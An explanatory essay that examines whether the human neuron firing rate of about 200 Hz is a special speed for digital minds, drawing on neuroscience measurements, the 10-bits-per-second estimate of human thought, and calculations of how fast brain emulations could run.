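# Is the human neural firing rate of about 200 Hz a special speed for digital minds?

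## The 200 Hz figure and the question it raises

Nerve cells in the human brain signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and a cell rarely sends more than a few hundred per second. A computer chip goes through billions of steps in the same time. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that neurons peak at about 200 Hz (200 times per second), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz (2 billion times per second). By these figures the chip is ten million times faster, a difference of seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

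The comparison comes first in Bostrom's list of ten advantages he expected digital intelligences to have over people, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He drew a fairly narrow conclusion from it, about work made up of serial steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. He estimated that the brain's cells are so slow that anything it does in under a second can use not much more than a hundred serial steps, perhaps only a few dozen, so it has to rely on huge numbers of cells working in parallel. A chip can run a very long sequence of steps in a second, which matters because many practically important algorithms are hard to split into parallel steps.

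A mind running on chips would have no evident reason to keep to the human pace. Anna Salamon had already argued in an October 2009 talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, that the timescale of human thought is one possibility among many. Salamon was a former NASA researcher, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), and worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the conference. She noted that water drops change in seconds, continents over hundreds of millions of years, biological species over millions of years, and human culture over thousands of years or mere months. She said that a mind's speed likewise depends on its hardware. Neurons can fire in five milliseconds, which works out at 200 Hz, and transistors are much faster. Someone with a working computer copy of a brain might get it to run five times as fast by buying five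 times the hardware. David Wood's summary from the same day, also titled *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (2009), records the same step in the argument.

Salamon wanted to show that an "intelligence explosion", in which smart machines design smarter ones, could come suddenly. She cared more about how fast AI might arise than about how fast it would think. Her examples are evidence that human speed is not a limit on all thinking, but they don't settle whether it is special in some other way.

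### Neurons, clocks and tokens

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons. When it receives enough input, the voltage across its membrane rises sharply and falls back. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels along the cell's output fibre to the next cells. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. At 200 Hz, the spikes come five milliseconds apart, but most neurons usually fire far less often.

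The 200 Hz figure is a round number, and writers vary it. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say the fastest neurons fire only 100 times per second. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) also use 200 Hz, but as a convention for comparing methods of recording neurons. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they multiply the number of neurons a method can record at once by its readings per second, counting at most 200 readings per second for any method. They chose this cap as a compromise between fast electrodes and slower optical imaging, so it isn't evidence of how quickly a brain thinks.

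A processor's clock is an electrical signal that switches back and forth at a steady rate and keeps the circuits in step. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second, so at 2 GHz a cycle lasts half a billionth of a second. In one cycle, a processor core does a few simple operations, such as adding two numbers. A neuron combines signals from many others before it fires. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post from 2026, counts 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections in a human brain, or about 2,000 connections per neuron. Dividing clock speed by firing rate therefore doesn't account for how much a core does per cycle or a neuron does per spike.

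A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, and there are two broad ways to get one. The first is whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes this as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. A simulation copies only the outward results, while an emulation also copies the internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. No human emulation exists, and work on the human brain is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

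Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as a success if it produces the same behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference". By their definition, an emulation can succeed without running at human speed.

The other way is to build an AI system without copying any brain. Today's language models are the nearest case. They write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of words, and produce them one after another because each token depends on those before it. Tokens per second is therefore a natural measure of a model's pace, but it is easy to confuse latency, which is how long one result takes, with throughput, which is how much work a system does per second in total. Only latency bears on how fast a single mind thinks. A data centre that answers ten thousand people at once has a high throughput, but each person may still wait as long as they would if it were answering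 them alone.

### The speedup factor and the scale of speeds

To compare minds of different kinds, it helps to have one number. The speedup factor is the thinking time a mind gets through, counted in human-equivalent seconds, per second of outside time:

speedup factor = subjective time ÷ outside time

Subjective time here means time measured by how much thinking a mind does. A living person has a speedup factor of 1. At a factor of 1,000, an eight-hour working day (28,800 seconds) passes in about 29 seconds on an outside clock. Neuroscientists who time brain simulations usually quote the inverse, the real-time factor, which is the number of seconds a computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. A real-time factor of 4 is a speedup factor of 1/4.

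In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since four hours at the first speed equals about four and a half years of human time, and eight hours at the second equals a little over 900 years.

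An emulation's speedup factor has a clear meaning because the emulation can be timed against a brain. For other AI systems, the factor depends on the task and means little unless the activity is specified. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) partly by its ability to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the models of the day, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but also wrote of AI systems that operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, of ten machine actions for every human one.

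Other writers consider speeds much further from 1 in both directions. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, or "ems", uses "kilo-em" for an em running at a thousand times human speed and "milli-em" for one running at a thousandth. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) gives Hanson's middle estimate for the very slowest ems as one ten-billionth of human speed. The table lists these figures in order.

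| Speedup factor | Outside time for an eight-hour day of thinking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | about 9 million years | slowest ems, middle estimate (Grace) |
| 10⁻³ | about 11 months | milli-em (Hanson) |
| 1 | 8 hours | a living person |
| 10 to 100 | 48 minutes to 5 minutes | "powerful AI" (Amodei) |
| 10³ | 29 seconds | kilo-em (Hanson) |
| 10⁴ | 3 seconds | a thesis in an afternoon (Bostrom) |
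| 10⁶ | 0.03 seconds | a millennium in a working day (Bostrom) |
| 10⁷ | 0.003 seconds | the ratio of chip clock to peak firing rate, if it carried over to thought |

The rows climb by powers of ten because the speeds span too wide a range for an ordinary scale. On a ruler that put human speed one millimetre from zero, the kilo-em would be a metre from zero and the last row ten kilometres, while every mind slower than a person would be crowded into the first millimetre. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so a milli-em is as far below a person as a kilo-em is above. Ratios also matter most in practice, because a tenfold gain in speed cuts any wait for an answer to a tenth, whatever the starting speed. Human speed is at zero on this scale only because people chose it as the unit (the logarithm of 1 is 0).

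### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

The 200 Hz figure is the most pulses that one neuron sends in a second, whereas the speed of human thought is how quickly a whole person does something, such as recognise a face or add up a bill. Researchers who try to measure the speed of thought use different units. Isaacs-Thomas (2025), in *Can't This Thing Go Any Faster?*, reported an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology that people think at around 10 bits of information per second. Converting a neuron's firing rate into bits per second for a person would require a theory of how the brain turns spikes into thought.

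Suppose a brain emulation runs at a speedup factor of 1,000. Measured by an outside clock, its model neurons can fire up to 200,000 times a second. In its own subjective time they still peak at 200 Hz, because a faithful copy keeps the timing of every cell relative to the rest. The same would be true at a factor of one millionth. Since fast and slow emulations have the same firing rate in subjective time, that rate cannot single out one speed as special. A language model has no spikes to count. A speedup factor of 1, the pace of a living human being, could still be special.

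### Four senses of "special"

Human thinking speed might be a physical limit. Neurons can fire only so fast, and that limit may come from the cells or from thinking itself. If it comes from thinking itself, no hardware could run a human-like mind any faster. Measurements of neurons and calculations from the physics of computing are both relevant evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the laws of physics permit minds tens of thousands of times faster than people, though some critics dispute the inference from fast components to fast thought.

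It might instead be a likely starting point, the speed at which digital minds first appear. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that early emulations would probably run slower than the brain if computing power was the bottleneck. The 2026 forum post forecasts emulations running at up to about five times real time. Even a correct forecast wouldn't show where speeds will settle, because later hardware can change them. For AI that doesn't copy a brain, the starting speed depends on the software and the chips, and a speed near the brain's would need a separate explanation.

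A third possibility is an economic optimum, the speed that users would pay for if they could choose. Running a mind faster takes more hardware at any one moment, and a fast mind may spend much of its time waiting. Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world or of other software could hold back powerful AI. But a slow emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, could not deal with the physical world in real time. Human speed might suit work alongside people but be a poor choice for other work. In Hanson's model, the typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed.

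Lastly, human speed might mark a threshold beyond which a mind differs in kind. Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what humans do, only faster, and "quality superintelligence" for one that does things humans cannot do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, says that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each handles well, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. Whether enough extra time amounts to a new ability is therefore open to dispute, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's terms.

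There could also be a threshold below which a mind is too slow to be useful. In the 2009 talk, Salamon considered people working through another intelligence's program step by step, taking eons to get through a single second of its thought. She dismissed this as useless because intelligence "is about responding to events as they happen". On that view, the threshold depends on how quickly the relevant events unfold, so a mind too slow to hold a conversation might still be quick enough to manage a forest.

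## Measurements of neurons and of human thinking speed

### Where the 200 Hz figure comes from

Bostrom qualified his figure in an endnote to *Superintelligence*. He wrote that only some neurons reach 200 Hz, mainly in short bursts, and that most have "more sedate firing rates". He described the few "chattering" cells that may reach 750 Hz as extreme outliers.

He cited Gray and McCormick (1996) and Steriade and colleagues (1998). *More Gamma More Predictions*, a later paper on brain rhythms, describes Gray and McCormick's chattering cells as a subclass of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer). When an experimenter injects current into a chattering cell or shows the animal a suitable image, the cell tends to fire bursts of spikes in step with the gamma rhythm (roughly 25 to 100 cycles per second). So 200 Hz is far above the average rate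 and well below the record, and many neurons can reach it briefly when strongly stimulated.

The 200 Hz figure also appears without a source. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* collected informal estimates from websites and articles, ranging from less than 1 to 200 spikes per second. These estimates lacked references and often conflicted, and AI Impacts gave them little weight.

### How often neurons fire

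The most direct human data come from people with electrodes deep in the brain. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports recordings of 1,854 units in such people as they moved through a virtual environment and did memory tasks. The median firing rate was 2.0 Hz. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the middle half of the units fired between 0.6 and 4.7 times per second. Some units combined the spikes of several cells, so the rates for single cells are probably a little lower.

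These rates followed a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports the same shape for rats listening to tones. In this distribution, most cells fire slowly and a few fire much faster, so the mean is well above the median and neither describes a typical cell very well.

Electrodes also tend to miss cells that hardly fire. AI Impacts estimates that they miss about 90% of neurons for this reason, which would make many published averages about ten times too high. It applies this correction to recordings from visual areas of the cortex, which averaged 3 to 4 Hz in anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 Hz in awake macaques. Its best guess for the average neuron in the human brain is 0.1 to 2 Hz.

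Peak rates are much higher, especially in "fast-spiking" cells, which make up a third or more of the cortex's inhibitory neurons (those that suppress activity in other cells). Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) measured their maximum firing rates in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*. They injected increasingly strong currents into 92 cells, in slices of living tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most with epilepsy, until the spikes began to shrink. Over half a second, the human cells averaged at most 338 Hz. The shortest gap between two spikes corresponded to 453 Hz on average, and to 856 Hz in the fastest cell.

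Monkey cells fired faster under the same treatment, at 450 Hz over half a second. Mouse cells fired at 215 Hz in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and at 415 Hz in the primary visual cortex. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that disease had changed the human cells, though cells from patients with and without epilepsy did not differ significantly. They also recorded from an awake monkey as it looked at a target. Its probable fast-spiking cells spent little time near the top of their range, and about one in twenty intervals between spikes was short enough to correspond to more than 363 Hz.

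The highest recorded firing rates come from "mossy fibres", which carry signals into the cerebellum. This structure at the back of the brain helps control movement. *The cerebellar mossy fiber synapse as a model for high-frequency transmission* (Delvendahl and Hallermann, 2016) reports that these fibres briefly reach about 1,000 Hz in living animals and average about 350 Hz during short bursts. In tissue slices, experimenters have driven them to 1,600 Hz. In *Ultrafast action potentials mediate kilohertz signaling at a central synapse*, Ritzau Jost, Delvendahl and colleagues (2014) recorded from both sides of the synapse (the junction between two neurons) and found that signals reached the receiving cells reliably at up to about 1,000 Hz.

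Neurons also fire at very high rates in awake animals, which suggests that the laboratory result was not an artefact. In *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission*, van Beugen, Gao and colleagues (2013) stimulated the senses of awake rabbits and mice. Granule cells, which receive mossy-fibre signals, responded with bursts of tens of spikes at more than 800 Hz.

| Firing rate | Cells | Conditions |
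|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 Hz | average neuron, human brain | estimate (AI Impacts) |
| 2 Hz | median of 1,854 human units | memory tasks (*MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*) |
| 14 to 18 Hz | visual cells, macaque | awake, before correction for silent cells (AI Impacts) |
| 338 Hz | fast-spiking cells, human | half a second of injected current (Wang and colleagues) |
| 450 Hz | fast-spiking cells, monkey | the same |
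| about 800 Hz | chattering cells | within bursts, living animals (Delvendahl and Hallermann) |
| about 1,000 Hz | mossy fibres, rodents | brief peaks, living animals (Delvendahl and Hallermann) |
| 1,600 Hz | mossy fibres, rodents | tissue slices (Delvendahl and Hallermann) |

Neural firing rates range from an average of about 1 Hz to about a thousand times that at the fastest synapses. Dividing a chip's clock speed by "the" firing rate can therefore give answers a thousand times apart, depending on which neurons are used and whether they are resting or firing as fast as they can.

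### What caps the rate

A spike begins when sodium channels in the cell's membrane open and let charged sodium atoms rush in. The channels then shut off and need time to recover. For the first 1 to 2 milliseconds, called the absolute refractory period, no stimulus can make the cell fire again. After that, until about 3 to 4 milliseconds have passed, the cell will fire only if the stimulus is stronger than usual. AI Impacts, which took these times from a physiology website, infers a ceiling of 250 to 1,000 Hz for ordinary neurons. At 200 Hz, spikes are 5 milliseconds apart, which is just long enough for a typical cell to recover completely.

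Faster cells have shorter spikes, which let them exceed the limit. Mossy-fibre spikes last only about a tenth of a millisecond, measured at half their height, because the sodium channels and the potassium channels that end the spike work unusually quickly. Wang and colleagues also found that human fast-spiking cells with spikes narrower by a tenth of a millisecond had maximum rates about 175 Hz higher. The maximum rate therefore depends on which proteins a cell has in its membrane, and it has evolved to differ between cells.

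A neuron's timing can be much more precise than its firing rate suggests, because a neuron can fire at any moment once it has recovered, and the timing carries information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that a single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within 1 millisecond. A clock that ticked 200 times a second could time the same event only to within 5 milliseconds.

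Hearing can resolve even shorter times. Keine and Englitz (2025) note in *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* that listeners can detect a 10-microsecond difference in when a sound reaches each ear. That is about a hundredth of the length of an average spike and one five-hundredth of the interval between spikes at 200 Hz. Cells in the brainstem detect the difference by comparing the inputs from the two ears. Their voltage responds within a fraction of a millisecond, compared with about 10 milliseconds in the human cortical cells that Wang and colleagues tested.

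### Why most neurons are quiet

Spikes use a lot of energy because after each one the cell has to pump sodium out and potassium back in. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* goes through a calculation that Lennie published in 2003. Brain scans of glucose use imply that the human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute. A drug that stops the pumps cuts energy use by about 50%, so roughly half of the ATP goes to pumping sodium and potassium. Of that half, holding the cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹ molecules, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.

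One spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which limits the cortex to about 2.7 billion spikes per second across its 19 billion neurons. Lennie estimated the average rate at 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron, or about one every six seconds.

The same energy supply limits how many neurons can be active at once. At 50 Hz, it could support about 54 million active neurons, or 0.3% of those in the cortex, with nothing left for the others. At 200 Hz, it could support fewer than one in a thousand. If the whole cortex fired at 200 Hz, spikes alone would take about 160 times the energy that the cortex now uses for everything. Bostrom puts the brain's power at about 20 watts, and Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 44% of that, so the spikes would take around 1,400 watts, about as much as an electric heater.

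These estimates are rough. Lennie scaled up the energy a spike uses in rats to account for humans' larger neurons, and other researchers attribute a much bigger share of the brain's energy to signalling. AI Impacts notes that even if signalling used nearly all the energy, the estimated rate would rise only about eightfold, to a little over one spike per second, which is less than a hundredth of 200 Hz.

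Slow firing is not always the more efficient design. Delvendahl and Hallermann argue that there are good evolutionary reasons to have fewer, faster neurons. One neuron firing at 20 Hz sends as many spikes as four firing at 5 Hz, and the animal has three fewer cells to feed and carry. Mossy fibres are surprisingly energy-efficient, although fast firing was thought to waste energy. Large numbers of slow cells may still suit the cortex, where single connections are weak and many of them loop back. Delvendahl and Hallermann also cite an earlier argument that the energy supply may limit the brain's processing to a timescale of milliseconds. If so, the limit depends on how much energy an animal can get from food, and a machine with an external power supply would not share it.

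### The hundred-step argument

One way to relate the speed of neurons to the speed of thought is to count the steps the brain can take one after another. Bostrom, citing Feldman and Ballard (1982), claims that it can fit only about a hundred into a second. Suppose a step is the time in which one neuron receives signals, reaches its threshold and sends a spike to the next. If that takes 5 milliseconds, the brain can fit 200 steps into a second. If it takes 10 milliseconds, which is closer to the response time of the cortical cells above, it can fit 100.

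Zheng and Meister describe an experiment by Hick in which participants watched between two and ten lamps and pressed the key that matched whichever one lit up. They took hundreds of milliseconds to respond, and the time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hyman later repeated the experiment and found that people gained about 5 bits of information per second. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) At that rate, doubling the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second, which is enough time for 20 steps of 10 milliseconds.

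Recognising things takes about as long. A reader's eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters. In another study, 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. All of them could name at least one object and most could name two, but only one person ever named three. The 2018 world champion at memorising packs of cards took 12.74 seconds for 52 cards, or about a quarter of a second per card, including the time to place each card in memory.

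A quarter of a second has room for 25 to 50 steps, but not all of them are available for thinking. The eye's cone cells can change their signal only about 20 times per second, and the muscles need time to respond. Bostrom's endnotes give signal delays of under 1 millisecond to 100 milliseconds between parts of the central nervous system, so one slow link could use up the time of ten steps. His estimate of "perhaps only a few dozen" steps looks about right. The card and reading times measure how often a new item comes in, so if the brain starts on one card before it has finished with the last, each card may take longer than a quarter of a second. Reaction times avoid this problem because the clock stops when the person responds.

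Neurons that fire at an average rate of 0.16 Hz, or about once every six seconds, can together take a step every few milliseconds because successive steps can use different neurons. A neuron that has been silent for six seconds can still respond within milliseconds when its input arrives. The length of a step depends on how soon a neuron responds, which is only loosely related to its average firing rate or even its maximum.

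The argument limits the number of steps in a sequence, but not the number of cells working at each step. Many useful computations need only a few steps, with many units working in parallel at each one. AlexNet, an early image-recognition program, sorts photographs into a thousand categories by passing them through eight successive layers of artificial neurons. It has 650,000 neurons in total, which Zheng and Meister equate with a few square millimetres of cortex. People take seconds or minutes over computations that need more steps, such as a sum with many digits. The argument does not require a step to take 5 milliseconds on other hardware.

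### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured human speed by how much information a person's behaviour carries per second. Their first example is Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry up to 20 bits, enough to pick out one item from about a million. A player needs a few seconds to think of the item, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less.

Typing allows a better calculation. An expert types two words per second, with about five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, far less than the number of keys would suggest:

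2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Typists slow down sharply when typing random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. Holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't change the text, so that difference adds nothing to the total.

Slow fingers are an obvious possible explanation for the low rates measured in people, and blindfolded speedcubing allows a test. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of studying. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any need to move quickly. If hand speed were the limit, studying should have taken much less time than solving, which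 took about 7.3 seconds.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a key when a lamp lights | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Naming objects seen for half a second | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

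The rates, all from Zheng and Meister, vary by a factor of about ten, so "10 bits per second" is a rough middle value. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, which reported the paper's publication in the journal Neuron in January 2025, gives the usual range as 5 to 20 bits per second. The figures for speech and reading are well above that range. Zheng and Meister say that the speech estimate still includes much of the redundancy of language, and that a difference of a few times hardly matters compared with the gap they want to explain.

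The senses take in far more information than a person gives out. A cone cell's voltage can take about 100 distinguishable values and has a bandwidth of about 20 Hz, which a standard formula for noisy channels converts to about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones of one eye could therefore carry about 1.6 billion bits per second, over a hundred million times the person's output. Much of this information is lost before it leaves the eye. The optic nerve can transmit at most about 100 million bits per second, because it has a million fibres, strong stimuli can drive them at an average of 50 Hz, and a spike carries about 2 bits.

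By the same calculation, a single neuron in the cortex that fires a few times per second transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister find no convincing explanation for this. They reject unreliable neurons as an explanation because single neurons are precise and computer models of simple decisions need only a couple of thousand cells. They attribute much of the gap to the brain handling one task at a time. Chess grandmasters, for instance, consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all together would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit may go back to early animals whose brains steered them towards food, since an animal can only move in one direction at a time.

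#### Objections to the estimate

Some people seem to take in far more than 10 bits per second. In a 1970 report, one person apparently memorised patterns of 10,000 random dots after two minutes with each, which would be around 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no one has published a confirmation and because people with true photographic memory should win memory contests but don't. The feeling of seeing a whole scene in detail is also weak evidence of a higher rate. We see sharply only in a small area around the point of gaze, and we see detail elsewhere by moving our eyes there.

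Unconscious learning is harder to rule out. The brain might store far more than anyone can report, and Zheng and Meister concede that no experiment could refute the most general form of this idea, since behaviour is the only way to check. They do examine one case, in which kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes developed a visual cortex suited to the stripes. Narrowing the range of orientations from 360 degrees to 40 takes only about 3 bits, because the same adjustment applies everywhere in the visual field.

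The two figures are also not quite comparable. The figure for the eye is a capacity, the most it could transmit with ideal input, whereas the figure for typing allows for the predictability of real English. Natural scenes are predictable too, so a similar reduction for the eye would shrink the gap, but only an enormous one would close it. The choice of what to count matters more. The typing figure counts only the text, but the nervous system also keeps the typist upright, controls breathing and adjusts the force of each finger.

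Bits per second are also a poor measure of slow, deep thought. A chess player who spends ten minutes thinking about a position and then picks one of about 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. Zheng and Meister's figure is best read as the rate at which people can take in and act on information when they are hurrying. It is weak evidence of how fast the steps between input and action happen.

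### Animals and flicker

Comparing species is another way to ask whether human speed is unusual. Biologists often use the flicker-fusion rate, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. For people it is about 60 Hz in good light. Many flying insects and some small birds can see flicker at well over 100 Hz, and small, agile animals generally have higher rates than large, slow ones. Hanson's economic model also links smaller bodies with faster minds. A higher flicker-fusion rate does not necessarily mean that a fly experiences more time in a second than a person does.

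The flicker test, however, mostly measures the eyes. Its result depends on how quickly light-sensitive cells recover and on how bright the light is. Timing precision also differs between one person's senses. Someone who cannot see flicker at 100 Hz can still hear a 10-microsecond difference in when a sound reaches each ear, but this is not taken to mean that people experience life faster through hearing.

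Zheng and Meister analysed an experiment in which a tethered fly tried to turn with a moving scene, and found that its steering carried only 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about a hundred times more information about the same kind of motion. A fly in free flight controls more than one movement and would probably have a higher rate, but Zheng and Meister could find no measurement for a whole fly. An animal can evidently have fast vision and slow behaviour, and neither shows how long a second feels to it.

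### A limit on cells or a limit on thinking

Neurons have a maximum firing rate because their ion channels need time to recover and spikes use energy. This maximum is nearly twice as high in one part of the mouse cortex as in another, and it is higher in monkey neurons than in human ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that faster neurons might help monkeys react quickly in the trees, though they had no behavioural evidence. On present evidence, a higher maximum firing rate doesn't make thought faster in general. 200 Hz is therefore unlikely to be a physical limit on minds.

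The bottleneck of about 10 bits per second is a better candidate for a special speed, because nobody knows its cause. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He also thought it was probably a result of evolutionary history, in which case it would be specific to brains rather than a property of thinking in general. Even if any coherent mind has to attend to one thing at a time, a digital mind could take each step faster. An emulation that ran all its model neurons a thousand times faster would act at about 10,000 bits per second by an outside clock, whatever causes the bottleneck.

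The recordings give no reason to expect that digital minds will start out at human speed, since how long each step takes would depend on the computer. Low average firing rates might help early emulations run faster, because there are fewer spikes to process. The strongest reason in these sources for digital minds to run at human speed is that some surroundings are suited to it. Zheng and Meister point out that roads and junctions suit drivers who process about 10 bits per second, and that programs may enter tournaments of the video game StarCraft against people only if the organisers slow them down to a human rate of play.

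## Calculations from component speeds and physical limits

Ion channels need time to recover, which limits how fast a neuron can fire, but a digital mind running on a chip doesn't have this limit. Chips are limited instead by how fast transistors switch, how long signals take to cross the machine, and how much heat operations give off. Several writers have used figures for these limits to estimate how fast a digital mind could run, and their estimates range from ten thousand to hundreds of millions of times human speed.

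### From fast parts to fast minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made an early version of the argument in *True Sources of Disagreement* (Yudkowsky, 2008), during a debate with Hanson. He wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send spikes at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He added that a synaptic operation (one signal passing through one synapse) gives off about a million times the minimum heat for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He concluded that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking it, cooling it or using an exotic kind of computer.

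The conclusion depends on all three comparisons. Fast transistors make each step short, and fast signals let the parts of a brain-sized machine communicate quickly enough to keep up. In the heat comparison, a machine that did a million times as many operations per second, each with a millionth of the energy, would give off no more heat than a brain does. If that comparison is wrong, the machine might still run a million times faster, but it would get much hotter.

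Bostrom's ratio of ten million comes from switching speed alone (2 GHz divided by 200 Hz). Neither he nor Yudkowsky allowed for the amount of work a neuron does per spike. Yudkowsky and Soares added an allowance in 2025. They supposed that a machine might need 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike. With a 1 GHz chip and a neuron that fires 100 times per second, the sum is:

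1,000,000,000 cycles per second ÷ 1,000 cycles per spike = 1,000,000 spikes per second

1,000,000 spikes per second ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

Bostrom's figures give the same answer with the same allowance. Dividing 2 billion by 200 gives 10 million, and the allowance of 1,000 accounts for the entire drop from there to 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the divisor of 100 as a figure for the fastest neurons. It is too low for those, but about right for the brain's sequential steps, which take around 10 milliseconds each and set the pace of a chain of thought.

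### What the 1,000 operations stand for

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* explains the allowance with a simple model of the brain in which each neuron is either firing or silent at any moment. A large bank of transistors could store the pattern of firing neurons, and hard-wired circuits could compute the next pattern. Such a device would run at transistor speed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it could do what a brain does, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates. The device also couldn't learn, because nothing could change its wiring.

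Yudkowsky and Soares then make the task harder by assuming that hundreds of transistors represent the strength of one neuron's spike, and that the strength changes at 999 points along the way, with each change depending on the one before. The transistors would have to switch 1,000 times in a row for every spike. They consider this assumption very generous, and it still leaves the machine 10,000 times faster than a person.

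The allowance covers the spike's travel but not the process that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that process would take. They would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row, because biological computation tends to run in parallel with few sequential steps. They offer no measurement to support this judgement.

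### Total work and work in sequence

Critics online objected to the 10,000 figure in 2025, saying that a spike stands for far more than 1,000 operations. One of them counted at least one arithmetic operation per synapse each time a neuron fires. By that count, a neuron with 1,000 synapses already performs at least 1,000 arithmetic operations per spike, and each of those takes many transistor switches. The critic thought the true number might be in the billions.

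Defenders replied that the figure of 1,000 includes only operations done in sequence, and that any number of transistors can switch at the same time without adding to the delay. One defender noted that a circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates, each with at least four transistors, yet a multiplication takes about eight clock cycles.

The total number of operations in a job can be much larger than the number that must be done in sequence. For example, a simplified neuron with 2,000 inputs multiplies each input by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. With enough circuits, a machine can do all 2,000 multiplications at once. It can then add the results in pairs, which leaves 1,000 numbers, then 500, and so on, until one is left after 11 rounds. The job takes 3,999 operations in total but only 12 in sequence. At eight cycles each, those 12 take 96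 cycles, about a tenth of the allowance.

Another critic imagined 7,000 neurons that all connect to one another, and modelled one round of firing as the multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work, would take about a millisecond, or a million clock cycles, to do the roughly 700 billion arithmetic operations this requires. A reply corrected this calculation. The neurons have a single list of 7,000 activity levels at any moment, so the chip only has to multiply one grid by one list, which takes 7,000 times fewer operations. At the same rate, that would take about 140 cycles, provided the connection strengths were already next to the circuits that use them. Even the original estimate of a millisecond is a tenth of the 10 milliseconds the neurons would take.

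One critic withdrew his objection after hearing the defenders' case, and another thought he should have kept it. The defenders are right if the longest chain of dependent operations in a neuron is short and the machine has enough circuits to do everything else in parallel, and the critics are right otherwise. One participant suggested that the biological counterpart of a transistor switching might be a protein binding to another molecule. If an emulation had to follow such events one after another, 1,000 steps could be far too few.

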